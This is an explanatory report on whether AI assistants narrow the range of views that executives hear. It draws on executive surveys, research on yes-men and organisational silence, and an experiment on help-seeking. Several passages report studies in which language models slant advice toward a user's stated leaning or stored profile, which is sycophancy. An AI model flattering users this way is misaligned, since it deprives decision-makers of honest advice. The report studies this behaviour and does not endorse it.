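# Whether AI assistants narrow the range of views that executives hear

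## What it means for a leader to hear a range of views

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of writing to produce text. Senior executives use these assistants to summarise reports and draft emails. Some also ask them questions they used to take to colleagues, consultants or the board, such as which market to enter, whom to promote, whether to believe next year's forecast and whether to buy another company.

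Leaders take advice partly because no one person knows enough, and partly because advisers who disagree tend to expose mistakes. An AI assistant could add to that advice, but it could also narrow it in at least three ways. The executive may stop asking people, the assistant may confirm what the executive already thinks, or everyone may consult similar assistants and come back with the same recommendation.

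### How many executives ask AI about strategy

The Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) gives the most direct figures. In August and September 2025, the institute surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, at organisations with annual revenue or budgets above $10 billion. It asked how they used AI in strategic decisions, such as entering a market or acquiring a company. Of all respondents, 17% used it actively, meaning as standard practice at several stages of a decision, 42% used it selectively, for isolated decisions, and 31% were experimenting. Among the chief executives, the shares were 17%, 37% and 41%.

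The combined 59% overstates how many executives ask a chatbot for its opinion. Capgemini, a consultancy that sells AI projects, included older forecasting software in its definition of AI, so a finance chief with a machine-learning dashboard counts as a user. Only 29% of respondents said AI's main role in their decisions was to augment or challenge their thinking. Nearly all the others used it mainly for research and analysis, or for emails, notes and documents.

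*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, found fairly light use among executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical working week, 28% did not use AI at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. In the two countries where the researchers compared roles, chief executives used AI more than finance chiefs did. Average use for all purposes was about an hour and a half a week. An executive could ask AI about every large decision in that time, but such limited use could not replace many meetings.

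Both surveys are about a year old, and AI use was rising fast when they closed. Among the British executives surveyed, the share of non-users fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year. EconoTimes' *Confluent Director Says 62% of Executives Use AI in Decisions*, from October 2026, gives a newer figure for executives who use AI to make decisions. The press got that figure from a director at a data-software vendor, and it is best read as a sign that the Capgemini total has not fallen sharply.

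### What reaches the model

In an invented example, the chief executive of a manufacturing company leans towards buying a competitor, and she has five senior advisers. The heads of strategy, sales and marketing favour the purchase because it would increase market share, a reason all three took from one investment bank's presentation. The finance chief objects that the price assumes cost savings that the company failed to achieve in its last two takeovers. The head of operations objects because a friend at the competitor says its best engineers plan to leave, something nobody has written down.

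One evening the chief executive opens an assistant, attaches the bank's presentation and the competitor's accounts, and types a question. The model composes its answer from what it learned in training and from the text the assistant passes to it. That text includes her question (the prompt) and the attachments. It may also include web pages or company files, if the assistant has permission to search them, and stored history, meaning earlier conversations or a short profile that the assistant's memory feature has drawn from them. All this can fit easily. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) noted in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that the largest models could already take in more than a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once.

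None of this material includes the engineers' plans. An assistant could work out the finance chief's objection from the files on the last two takeovers, but the chief executive did not attach them. The documents she did attach came from a bank that probably earns its fee only if the deal closes. The assistant can ask her follow-up questions to learn what she knows and forgot to mention, but it cannot question the head of operations.

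Stored history has a second effect, because the model can use it to infer what she wants even when her question doesn't reveal it. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students, then generated personal advice with and without that material. Adding a memory profile was associated with a 45% rise in overly agreeable answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no significant change in those from GPT 5.1. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 14 models with synthetic users. Placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Neither experiment concerned business strategy, but the models differed enough that the choice of assistant matters.

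### How the wording of a question reveals a leaning

A leader who asks "Should we buy this company?" reveals little about their own view. "I've settled on buying it. Is it the better choice?" tells advisers which answer the leader prefers, and "How should we finance the purchase?" doesn't ask them whether to buy at all.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured how such differences change the answers of 106 models. Each item was a personal decision between two defensible options, from naming a cat to choosing a job offer, and the prompt allowed only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in every pair, so that a model's own preference between them cancelled out. Compared with a plain question, the words "I've settled on" raised the rate of yes answers by 24 points on average, with an increase in 105 of the 106 models. Since either option was reasonable, the extra yeses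 came from the user's wording and gave the user no information about the decision.

An assertion ending in "right?" drew about 7 points less agreement on average than the same plain question, and 32 points less from Claude Fable 5. One ending in "maybe?" drew 27 points more than "right?" did. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less under "right?" but 48 points more with a user who had settled on an answer. So an executive who has seen a model resist one leading question cannot count on it to resist another that is worded differently. The 24 points should not be assumed to apply to a ten-page memo on an acquisition, which is very different from a one-word answer about a cat. In a memo, a leaning might affect emphasis more than the verdict.

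When a question has a right answer, researchers can test whether following the user makes a model wrong. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,000 factual questions to 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with and without a user's opinion attached. Accuracy fell most, from about 57% to 28%, when the wording presented a wrong answer as one that the user and model already shared, by asking what "we" think. Whether the user claimed or disclaimed expertise made a difference of at most two points, which suggests that a chief executive's "we" could matter more than her credentials. Larger models followed wrong opinions less often, and many of the 14 are small by current standards, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the assistants that executives pay for. The direction of the effect matches that in *Ask Don't Tell*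 (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study in which answers became more slanted towards the user as the input moved from a question to a statement to a conviction.

### Views available, heard and heeded

The range of views is the number of substantively different and independently formed judgements that a leader hears before deciding. In the acquisition example, five people advise, but the range is three. The heads of strategy, sales and marketing count as one view because they give the same reason, taken from the same presentation. If the bank has the market share wrong, all three are wrong. The two objections count separately because they rest on different grounds and different information.

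An assistant's answer can be a fourth view if it does not simply repeat the chief executive's own leaning. Ten objections from one model still count as one judgement. Capgemini describes several executives who use AI in roughly this way. Kelly Jones, chief people officer at Cisco, asks it why an idea would not work, and the chair of a Finnish company used ChatGPT in board meetings to generate alternatives to management's proposals. Both practices add arguments. Tracey Franklin, an executive at Moderna, built personality profiles of the executive committee to see how its members might react to a recommendation. A predicted reaction may help her prepare for a meeting, but it cannot include new information that a colleague has not shared with anyone.

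A view is available if someone holds it and the leader could get it by asking. She has heard it if it reaches her before she decides, and has heeded it if it changes the decision or its terms. Suppose the head of operations speaks up and the chief executive buys the competitor anyway. She heard the objection but did not heed it, and the range stays at three. She may still be leading well, since she cannot follow five people who disagree, and she may have reason to think the engineers will stay. If the head of operations keeps quiet, the view is available but she never hears it. She buys the competitor in both cases, so the outcome alone does not show whether the range was narrow.

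The distinction also applies to objections from AI. Capgemini asked executives how they tend to respond when AI contradicts their judgement. Only 1% said they follow its recommendation, and 16% override it. Another 39% reason it through with the AI, 27% discuss it with their team, and 17% re-run the analysis or generate a new recommendation. These figures are self-reported. An executive who re-runs an analysis may catch an error, or may keep re-running it until the objection disappears.

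### Three routes to a narrower range, and overreliance

The first three terms below name the ways AI could narrow what leaders hear. Overreliance concerns how much weight an executive gives AI advice once she has it. An initial leaning is the option a person favours before taking advice.

| Term | Meaning | How it could occur without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Asking an AI assistant in place of a person whom the executive would otherwise have consulted | The chief executive skips the head of operations, gets a sceptical answer that other assistants would not give, and weighs it sensibly. |
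| Reinforcement | Advice moves a person further in the direction of their initial leaning | She consults all five advisers, and one assistant's sound and unusual argument for the deal makes her somewhat surer. |
| Sameness of advice | Different AI systems, or one system asked by different people, give much the same recommendation | Executives who lean opposite ways all get the answer "wait a year", weigh it sensibly and still consult their colleagues. |
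| Overreliance | Giving AI advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, given the other advice available | She hears everyone, then drops the deal because one assistant advised against it, although other assistants disagree and her finance chief knows more. |

An adviser can reinforce a leader's view without sycophancy, which means slanting advice towards the views or wishes of the person asking. If the chief executive is right about the deal, an honest adviser will agree with her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' measure therefore counts agreement as a fault only where the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Similarly, whether high trust in AI is overreliance depends on how accurate the AI is. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey in which a third of managers and executives who use AI trusted it over their own judgement,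 but that figure alone does not show that they relied on it too much.

In the acquisition example, displacement occurs because the chief executive never asks the two objectors for their views, though both are available. She spends the evening with the assistant, talks briefly to the head of strategy the next morning and signs a letter of intent. She has heard two views at most, the bank's and the assistant's. The assistant may well have raised some of the finance chief's concerns, since the business press often reports on takeovers that miss their promised savings, but it had no way to warn her about the engineers.

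An assistant can reinforce a leader's view without changing what she hears in the meeting. Suppose this time she tells the assistant that she has settled on the purchase and asks for the likely objections, with an answer to each. All five advisers then speak, and she hears the same three views as before. But she arrives with a reply to the finance chief already prepared, and she is less likely to heed him. The assistant's support doesn't count as a fourth view if it only followed from her own leaning. The range of views she hears shrinks only if her new confidence changes whom she hears from, for instance if she ends the discussion before the head of operations has spoken.

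If assistants give similar advice, they could narrow the range of views the chief executive hears even if she never uses one. The night before the meeting, each of the five advisers gives an assistant the bank's presentation and asks what to recommend. They all get much the same memo, which recommends buying but offering a little less. The finance chief decides that the lower price resolves his worry. The head of operations leaves out a friend's remark because it seems too weak beside ten pages of analysis. The chief executive hears five people agree and takes this as strong evidence, but their agreement is close to a single judgement, including any errors from the presentation and the models. She would find out only by asking each adviser what they thought before they consulted an assistant.

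## How people already filter what leaders hear

In the acquisition example, the chief executive hears three views only if her advisers tell her what they think, and they may have reasons not to. Whether an AI assistant narrows the range of views she hears therefore depends on how wide that range was before she had one. Economists and management researchers were finding gaps in what leaders hear decades before ChatGPT appeared. Subordinates guess what the boss wants to hear, peers flatter her, and employees keep quiet. The boss adds to the problem by choosing whom to ask and how closely to listen.

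### Why a sensible employee becomes a yes man

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that employees can end up agreeing with the boss even when she wants the truth. This problem arises when a firm has no objective measure of someone's work. A firm can count a salesperson's orders, but it can't easily check an analyst's estimate of what a competitor is worth, because the true value may not emerge for years. The boss has to judge the estimate against her own impression, which economists call subjective performance evaluation.

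In an invented example, a chief executive asks an analyst to value a competitor. If the analyst works hard, his estimate will have a typical error (a standard deviation) of $10 million. The chief executive has her own estimate, with a typical error of $20 million. To make him work hard, she pays him more the closer his report comes to her estimate.

Suppose first that he has no idea what her number is, and his analysis points to $80 million. She is estimating the same true value, so his best guess of her number is also $80 million, and he reports that. The scheme therefore rewards careful work, because careless work would take his report further from the truth and so, on average, further from her number.

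Now suppose she makes a remark in a meeting that suggests she has about $120 million in mind. The remark is a vague guide to her number, with a typical error of about $22 million. His own analysis is an equally good guide to it, because his error and hers combine to the same amount (√(10² + 20²) ≈ 22). His best guess of her number is therefore halfway between the two estimates, so he reports $100 million.

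An honest report would also have moved a little toward her opinion, since it contains some information about the company. But her remark has a squared error of 400 + 500 = 900, against 100 for his analysis, so it should get a tenth of the weight and move his estimate from $80 million to $84 million. The remaining $16 million of the change in his report is due to conformity.

The chief executive can only partly undo his shading, even if she knows exactly how he does it, because she doesn't know how he read her remark. If he had passed on his own estimate of $80 million, she could have combined it with hers and cut her typical error from $20 million to about $9 million. With the shaded report, she can cut it only to about $15 million. If she had announced her $120 million at the start, he would have reported $120 million without opening the accounts, and she would have learned nothing.

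In Prendergast's analysis, employees want to conform because of the incentives firms use to make them work. A firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay and keep its employees honest. The desire to conform is also likely to lead firms to have more decisions made at the top. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that firms need not choose between effort and honesty, because a well-designed contract can secure both. Conformity is therefore not inevitable, but such contracts probably help less at the top of a company, where much of what people want from the boss, such as a promotion or a recommendation to another board, is not in any contract.

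In *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that a boss who wanted good estimates would hide her own opinion until the last moment and discourage her staff from comparing notes. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) similarly shows that a manager who shares what she knows can weaken a worker's incentive to find things out. Yet bosses with yes men usually make their opinions plain. Hanson suggests that they want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them. He offers no data for either explanation, but if he is right, some leaders hear a narrow range of views because they prefer it.

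### Flattery and what it changes

In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) measured how often chief executives receive this kind of agreement. They surveyed 451 chief executives of randomly chosen American public companies with sales above $100 million, along with 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with them. In the previous year, the average colleague had given the chief executive a slightly exaggerated compliment about a strategic issue 3.64 times, and had expressed agreement on strategy without fully sharing the chief executive's opinion 3.31 times. The true figures may be higher, because these depend on people admitting to their own exaggerations. Chief executives with more social standing, for example from seats on prestigious boards, received more flattery, especially from people with less standing than themselves.

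The researchers also asked the chief executives and their colleagues to rate the chief executives' strategic judgement, and treated the difference between the two ratings as overconfidence. Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, and the overconfident ones were less likely to change strategy when their firms did badly. Over several years of follow-up, chief executives of firms with weak results were eventually 64% more likely to be dismissed if they received one standard deviation more flattery than average. That figure comes from a statistical model in which flattery leads to overconfidence, then to an unchanged strategy, then to continued poor results. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, and the simple correlation between flattery and overconfidence was a modest 0.24. They ruled out some other explanations, including that colleagues flatter weak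 leaders more, because flattered chief executives got no worse ratings from their colleagues than others did.

As a check, they counted how often colleagues had brought the chief executive bad news about results, competitors or the strategy itself, and flattered chief executives received as much of it as others did. So flattery seems to have made leaders less likely to heed warnings, without reducing the number they heard. Overstated agreement, however, does keep views from leaders. If a director doubts an acquisition but says he supports it, the chief executive never hears those doubts.

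These flatterers were mostly directors and executives at other companies, who might one day want a recommendation from her. A leader who suspects her staff of saying what she wants to hear may not get a franker opinion from a peer.

### Whom leaders ask, and how much they listen

Leaders also filter advice themselves by choosing whom to ask. McDonald and Westphal (2003), in *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, surveyed the chief executives of 241 large American companies, starting in January 1999. Each executive named the senior managers at other firms whom they had asked about strategy in the past year and said which were friends. The researchers checked the answers with many of those managers, then compared them with company records.

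McDonald and Westphal found that chief executives of poorly performing firms sought more advice from friends, people in their own industry and people with the same professional background, such as finance or marketing. They sought less from acquaintances and people unlike themselves. This pattern was associated with less change in strategy, and possibly with worse results later. In McDonald and Westphal's explanation, bad results make leaders doubt their own beliefs and turn for reassurance to people who are likely to share them. The number of people a chief executive consults can therefore overstate the range of views she hears. Ten friends in her own industry may add only one view if they all reason from the same assumptions.

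The survey left out advice from inside the company. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) describes a later study that found a similar pattern there, in which chief executives of firms with poor financial results consulted internal advisers who were less likely to offer fresh insight. However, McDonald, Khanna and Westphal (2008), in *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle*, found that some features of corporate governance encourage chief executives to seek advice from people who see strategic issues differently, and that firms perform better as a result.

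Powerful people may give advice little weight even when they have asked for it. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. The second measured advice taking directly in a judgement task, and the last two were experiments that varied how much power participants had. In the fourth study, participants with more power also gave less accurate final answers.

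In that last result, the researchers created the differences in power themselves, so the more powerful participants had no special knowledge to justify their confidence. This matters because ignoring advice is not always a mistake, since a chief executive may know more than her advisers. It is less certain how far the result applies to someone who has run a company for ten years, because some of her confidence will rest on experience.

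### What employees keep to themselves

Many employees with something awkward to report don't raise it at all, a pattern that the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken named organizational silence. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they attribute it to the beliefs that speaking up would bring negative repercussions and that it would make no difference. They cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

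Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about the same problem. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, the employees worked full-time in a variety of industries and had been in their jobs for an average of four years. Most had at some point been worried about an issue at work and not raised it with their boss. The sample was small and a single incident was enough to count, so the study can't show how much information companies lose this way. It is more useful for the reasons people gave. Morrison and See later worked with Caitlin Pan on a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of them of healthcare workers. NYU Stern reports that employees in these studies were more likely to withhold concerns when they felt they had little power compared with others at work. A chief executive has more power than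 anyone else at the company, so employees are probably most likely to withhold concerns from her.

Even a group with no fear and no flattery can fail to tell its leader what it knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups to choose between candidates in a simulated political caucus. The researchers divided the information so that each member saw a misleading part of it. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a small version with three members and two candidates:

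| Group member | Knows these points for A | Knows these points for B |
|---|---|---|
| First | Points 1 and 2 | Points 5, 6 and 7 |
| Second | Points 1 and 3 | Points 5, 6 and 7 |
| Third | Points 1 and 4 | Points 5, 6 and 7 |

Each member sees three points for B and two for A, so prefers B. Together, the members hold four points for A and three for B. When every member received all the information, groups chose the better candidate 83% of the time. When each member had only part of the information, groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had favoured at the start. Members could have pooled what they knew by talking, but they kept returning to facts that everyone already had and facts that supported their existing preferences.

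Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The researchers gave half of the information to everyone and split the rest among the three members. The groups spent more time on the shared half, but only discussing more of the unshared information improved their decisions.

The acquisition meeting has the same structure. Three advisers know the market-share argument from the bank's presentation, so each can support the others when they raise it. Only the head of operations knows about the engineers. If he mentions them once and nobody can add anything, the conversation may well return to market share, even though nobody tried to silence him.

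### What an AI adviser could add or remove

An AI assistant isn't seeking a promotion or a board seat. In the valuation example, the chief executive could not make the analyst forget her remark. With an assistant, she can open a new conversation, turn off stored history and ask what the competitor is worth without mentioning $120 million, so her number doesn't influence the estimate. She loses much of that advantage if she tells the assistant that she has settled on buying, since AI models can flatter too.

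Privacy is another advantage. McDonald and Westphal noted that chief executives are often reluctant to ask their directors about performance problems, possibly because they don't want to look indecisive or dependent to the people who monitor them. A chief executive can ask an assistant a basic question without that worry. The assistant could widen the range of views for a leader who would otherwise have asked nobody, or only a friend who shares her assumptions.

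An AI assistant could also help when people fail to share information. If all five advisers typed what they knew into the same assistant before the meeting, it could list the engineers' plans next to the market-share argument, and the chief executive would see both. This works only if the head of operations is willing to write down what his friend told him. An employee who is afraid to raise something aloud may be even more reluctant to put it in writing.

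A confident leader may discount even a frank answer from an assistant. A study by See and colleagues tested how power affects the use of advice from people, so it doesn't show whether powerful people discount a machine's advice as heavily. In the Capgemini survey, however, hardly any executives said they defer to an assistant's advice.

How much an executive loses by consulting an assistant instead of a person depends on which person it replaces. The chief executive loses very little if she skips a call to an old friend who would have praised her strategy, but if she skips the head of operations, she loses the one adviser who knows about the engineers. McDonald and Westphal found that leaders under pressure already cut back on advice from people unlike themselves. An assistant makes it easier to do without those people, so there is some reason to expect that it will replace advisers like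 the head of operations.

The people who do object are also few, and they may stop. Suppose the finance chief questions the promised savings and the chief executive answers with three paragraphs that an assistant wrote the night before. He may conclude that she had decided before he spoke. Employees stay silent partly because they expect speaking up to make no difference, so he and the head of operations, who watched the exchange, would both have less reason to object next time.

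## Whether AI replaces consultation with colleagues

In the acquisition example, AI replaces consultation if the chief executive asks an assistant about the deal and then sees no need to ask the head of operations. The best evidence of this would be records of whom executives consulted before and after they began using assistants. The published evidence is less direct. In surveys, executives describe their own habits and how far they trust AI. Experiments and workplace data give more reliable results, but mostly for people in less senior jobs.

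### What executives say

Three surveys suggest that many executives now favour AI over their colleagues' advice or their own judgement. Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0* (2026) covers 200 British business leaders, 62% of whom use AI to make decisions. Systems Digest's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI*, which carries Confluent's press release, reports that 46% rely on AI more than on their colleagues' advice and 65% say decision-making has become less collaborative since they adopted AI. In SAP's *US AI Survey Infographic* (2025), 74% of American executives had more confidence in AI for business advice than in their colleagues and friends. In a survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company, 32.8% of executives trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of individual contributors (employees who do not manage others), according to *Executives are more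 likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026).

| Survey | Sponsor's business | Who answered | When | What the main figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confluent | Software that moves company data in real time | 200 owners, founders and top executives at British private-sector companies | Second half of 2025 | Reliance on AI, and recollection of how decisions have changed |
| SAP | Business software | 300 top executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | December 2024 | Trust |
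| Charter | Workplace research and media | 5,002 American office workers who use AI, including 503 executives | August 2026 | Trust |

All three surveys rely on what executives say about themselves, and none recorded whom the executives consulted. Confluent's questions come closest to measuring whether AI replaces consultation, but an executive can rely on AI more than on her colleagues' advice without consulting them any less. She may hold the same meetings and give the assistant's analysis more weight, or she may never have paid her colleagues much attention.

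The 65% figure is more useful because it concerns a change, but Confluent describes that change in two ways. According to its press release, decisions became less collaborative "since adopting AI". Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* quotes the report's own wording, that they became less collaborative "as a result". An executive whose company had just cut a layer of management could agree with the first wording without believing that AI caused the change.

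Respondents also seem to have interpreted the questions loosely. The press release describes the 62% as using AI for the majority of their decisions, yet Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of executives in four countries used AI for an hour or less in a typical week. The two results are easiest to reconcile if Confluent's respondents counted every decision in which AI played a part. *The AI influence* (Milburn, 2026) lists some of those decisions. The most common was whether to adopt AI (47%), and 27% of leaders used it for workforce decisions such as hiring and firing.

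Confluent also had a product to promote. In the same survey, 91% of leaders said they would feel more confident using AI if it ran on real-time data, and 85% were looking to hire a dedicated data streaming engineer. The market research agency 3Gem ran the survey in the second half of 2025, according to CMOtech UK. The 62% that EconoTimes reported in October 2026 appears to be the same figure. If so, it is about as old as Capgemini's and doesn't show whether use has grown since.

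A more basic problem with SAP's 74% is that SAP has published two versions of it. The infographic compares AI with "colleagues and friends", but the press release, *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), compares it with "family and friends". An executive who would rather ask an AI assistant than her family about an acquisition may still consult her finance chief. *CEOs are turning to AI for business advice* (Lazarus, 2025) used the version with colleagues, and Batchelder repeated it in November 2026, so the press has mostly spread the stronger claim.

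The figure is also less precise than SAP states. SAP gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, which would be right for about 1,000 respondents. For 74% of 300 people, the standard formula gives about 5 points (1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 300)). *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice?* (Shein, 2025) reports that 85% of board members favoured AI's advice, against 58% of other executives. Those shares average 74% only if about three in five respondents sat on a board, so a sample with fewer board members would have given a lower overall figure.

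SAP came closer to asking about behaviour in another question. Of the executives surveyed, 55% worked at companies where AI insights had replaced or frequently bypassed "traditional decision-making". That phrase could refer to a debate among top executives or to a monthly spreadsheet.

Jared Coyle, SAP's chief AI officer for North America, told Lazarus that one reason to trust AI over a colleague is that the colleague has not just gone through two billion pieces of information. This is a good argument for asking an assistant about anything in the company's data, but it does not apply to engineers' plans that nobody has written down. Coyle also warned that executives must keep people involved in complicated, high-value strategic decisions.

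Charter's survey is newer and much larger, but its best-known result is about executives' trust in themselves, and an executive who doubts her own judgement might well consult more people. A more relevant result is that executives were more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague, as both Batchelder and International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026) reported. The ratio does not show how common this trust is among executives, since 10% is twice 5% and 60% is twice 30%.

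Charter surveyed only people who use AI at work, which left out the executives most likely to prefer a colleague. It also counted vice presidents as executives, and a large company can have hundreds of them. Managers below that level trusted AI over their own judgement about as often (34.8%) as executives did, so there is no sign that trust keeps rising towards the top of a company.

Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, told Batchelder that AI is good at summaries and high-level answers, which are much of what leaders need, while workers deal with specifics, where its gaps are easier to see. If he is right, executives may trust AI more than workers do partly because they ask it easier questions. He also described a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and then quizzes her on it, trusting the tool over a peer who spent weeks on the work. In this example, the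 finance chief still hears his colleague's view, though he may not heed it.

Even within this survey, trust does not reliably predict behaviour. 81% of executives said they always or usually check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Elliott thinks this is because executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. If executives sometimes use answers they do not trust, they may also consult colleagues they trust less than AI, out of habit or because company rules require it.

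### Employees who ask a chatbot first

MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training, asked ordinary employees more directly whether they consult AI instead of colleagues. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that the company surveyed over 22,000 employees across ten regions in June and July 2026. Among those who regularly use AI, 74% now ask a chatbot questions that they would previously have asked a colleague. The survey also found that 59% of workers ask colleagues for second opinions less often than they did before using AI, and 48% have fewer spontaneous conversations during the day.

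The 74% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it could include someone who now asks a chatbot about spreadsheet formulas but takes everything else to colleagues. The fall in second opinions is more worrying, since a person who asks for one wants another judgement as well as a fact. Both figures depend on employees remembering how often they used to ask. MyIQ cautions that its findings do not establish that AI directly weakens relationships at work.

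HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* cites an ELMO Software survey of 1,068 Australian employees from the first half of 2026, in which 42% went to a manager or colleague by default and 44% said the choice depended on the task. This is compatible with MyIQ's result, since someone can regularly ask a chatbot small questions and still take the difficult ones to her manager.

Employees' use of AI can affect what a leader hears, because employees pass on information when they ask questions. If an analyst asks the finance chief why the projected savings from an acquisition are so high, the finance chief learns that someone doubts them. If the analyst asks a chatbot instead and gets a plausible answer, the finance chief may never hear about the doubt. A chief executive could hear fewer views because of how her staff use AI, even if she never uses it herself. In MyIQ's survey,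 46% said they now know less about how their colleagues think and approach problems.

### An experiment on asking for help

A survey cannot easily separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed while people were adopting it. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) addressed this with an experiment in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*. They wrote 36 short scenarios about an office worker with a presentation due the same day. The worker used an AI assistant for part of the job in 32 scenarios and did without one in the other four. They asked 248 people to imagine themselves as that worker. Most participants read eight scenarios with AI and two without.

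After each scenario, participants rated three statements from 1 to 5: that they would value a particular colleague's feedback on the task, that they would seek it, and that they would actively use it. The help-seeking score is the average of the three ratings. Chow and colleagues discarded 16 responses that took less than ten seconds, which left 2,444. Because the worker in the scenario had already used the assistant, the score measures whether people would still want to consult a colleague afterwards, which is close to what displacement means.

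On average, help-seeking was 0.24 points lower when the worker had used AI. The drop depended on the task:

| Task | What the worker wanted | Change in help-seeking with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | New ideas | −0.41 |
| Proofing | Feedback on the work | −0.26 |
| Assurance | Support for their own view of the task | −0.17 (could be chance) |
| Search | Information | −0.12 (could be chance) |

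The changes are modest. Even with AI, the average score for every task stayed above 3, the middle of the scale, so participants still leaned towards asking. Everyone saw a scenario without AI first, and scores drifted down slightly as participants worked through the ten scenarios. But Chow and colleagues adjusted for the order, and the drift was too small to explain the result.

The drop for brainstorming is the most relevant to strategy. People can usually tell when they have found a sales figure, but it is harder to tell whether a better idea is missing, and Chow and colleagues point out that AI's ideas can look complete when they are not. A chief executive who asks an assistant how to respond to a competitor may get eight well-written options. These might include buying the competitor but would probably not include hiring its unhappy engineers, because only the head of operations knows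 that they are unhappy. One participant expected better results from AI than from coworkers when looking for ideas. That may be true of the average idea, though whether AI's advice is better than a colleague's is a separate question.

Chow and colleagues also varied how the worker used AI. In half of the AI scenarios, the assistant supported the worker, who applied their own judgement. In the other half, the worker delegated the task to it. Help-seeking differed by only 0.04 points between the two, and the data were precise enough to rule out a difference much larger than 0.1. Chow and colleagues interpret this to mean that people who feel they have enough help see little need to ask for more, however they got it. An executive who uses an assistant only as a sounding board may therefore still want less advice from colleagues. Help-seeking also did not clearly differ between a general assistant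 and one that could search the company's own documents and messages.

Whether colleagues could see the worker's exchange with AI made the largest difference. Help-seeking was 0.31 points lower when the worker used AI privately than when the exchange was visible in a shared workspace. About half of the AI scenarios were of each kind, so the scores imply that help-seeking was roughly 0.4 points lower with private use than without AI, and only about 0.1 points lower with visible use. Participants said that a colleague who could see the exchange would not need the problem explained from scratch and would know they had already tried to solve it. Asking for help after using AI privately also means admitting to having used it. In a Charter survey reported by International Business Times, 36% of AI users had hidden their use from a manager, colleague or client, most often for fear of seeming incompetent.

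An executive who opens an assistant alone in the evening is using it privately, so the larger drop is more relevant to her, though the results may not apply to her. The study measured intentions, and people who say they would ask a colleague do not always do it. Chow and colleagues recruited participants online and chose only people who used AI at least a few times a week, did not distrust it and had no more than one direct report, which excluded anyone who ran a department. The colleagues in the scenarios were peers with similar experience, whereas a chief executive inside her own company mostly consults people who report to her.

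Only 21 participants described themselves as managers. In the scenarios with AI, they scored about 0.5 points higher on help-seeking than junior staff and 0.4 points higher than senior staff without a managerial role. The comparison did not include the scenarios without AI, so the difference may mean that these managers ask for more help in general, not that AI displaces less of their consultation.

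The experiment shows that using AI can make people less inclined to consult a colleague afterwards, but it is hard to predict whether the drop would be larger or smaller for a chief executive. It might be smaller because she can summon any of her advisers and asking their opinion is part of her job, so she has less to lose by asking. But it might be larger because a private assistant spares her the worry of looking indecisive.

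### Meetings, messages and work across departments

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large companies. Microsoft gave a randomly chosen half of them access to Copilot, an AI assistant built into their email, documents and video meetings. For six months, the software logged how long workers spent reading email and attending video meetings, and how long they took to complete documents. Because access was random, a difference between the groups would be good evidence that Copilot had an effect.

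*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a report on a large Microsoft experiment from the same rollout, found little sign that people had withdrawn from each other. Workers with the assistant replied to as many email conversations as colleagues without it, and did so somewhat faster. They often used it to summarise meetings, but the researchers saw no similar saving in meeting time. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), more than 90% of software developers reported no change in how often they met or how long they spent in meetings, whether they used AI frequently or not.

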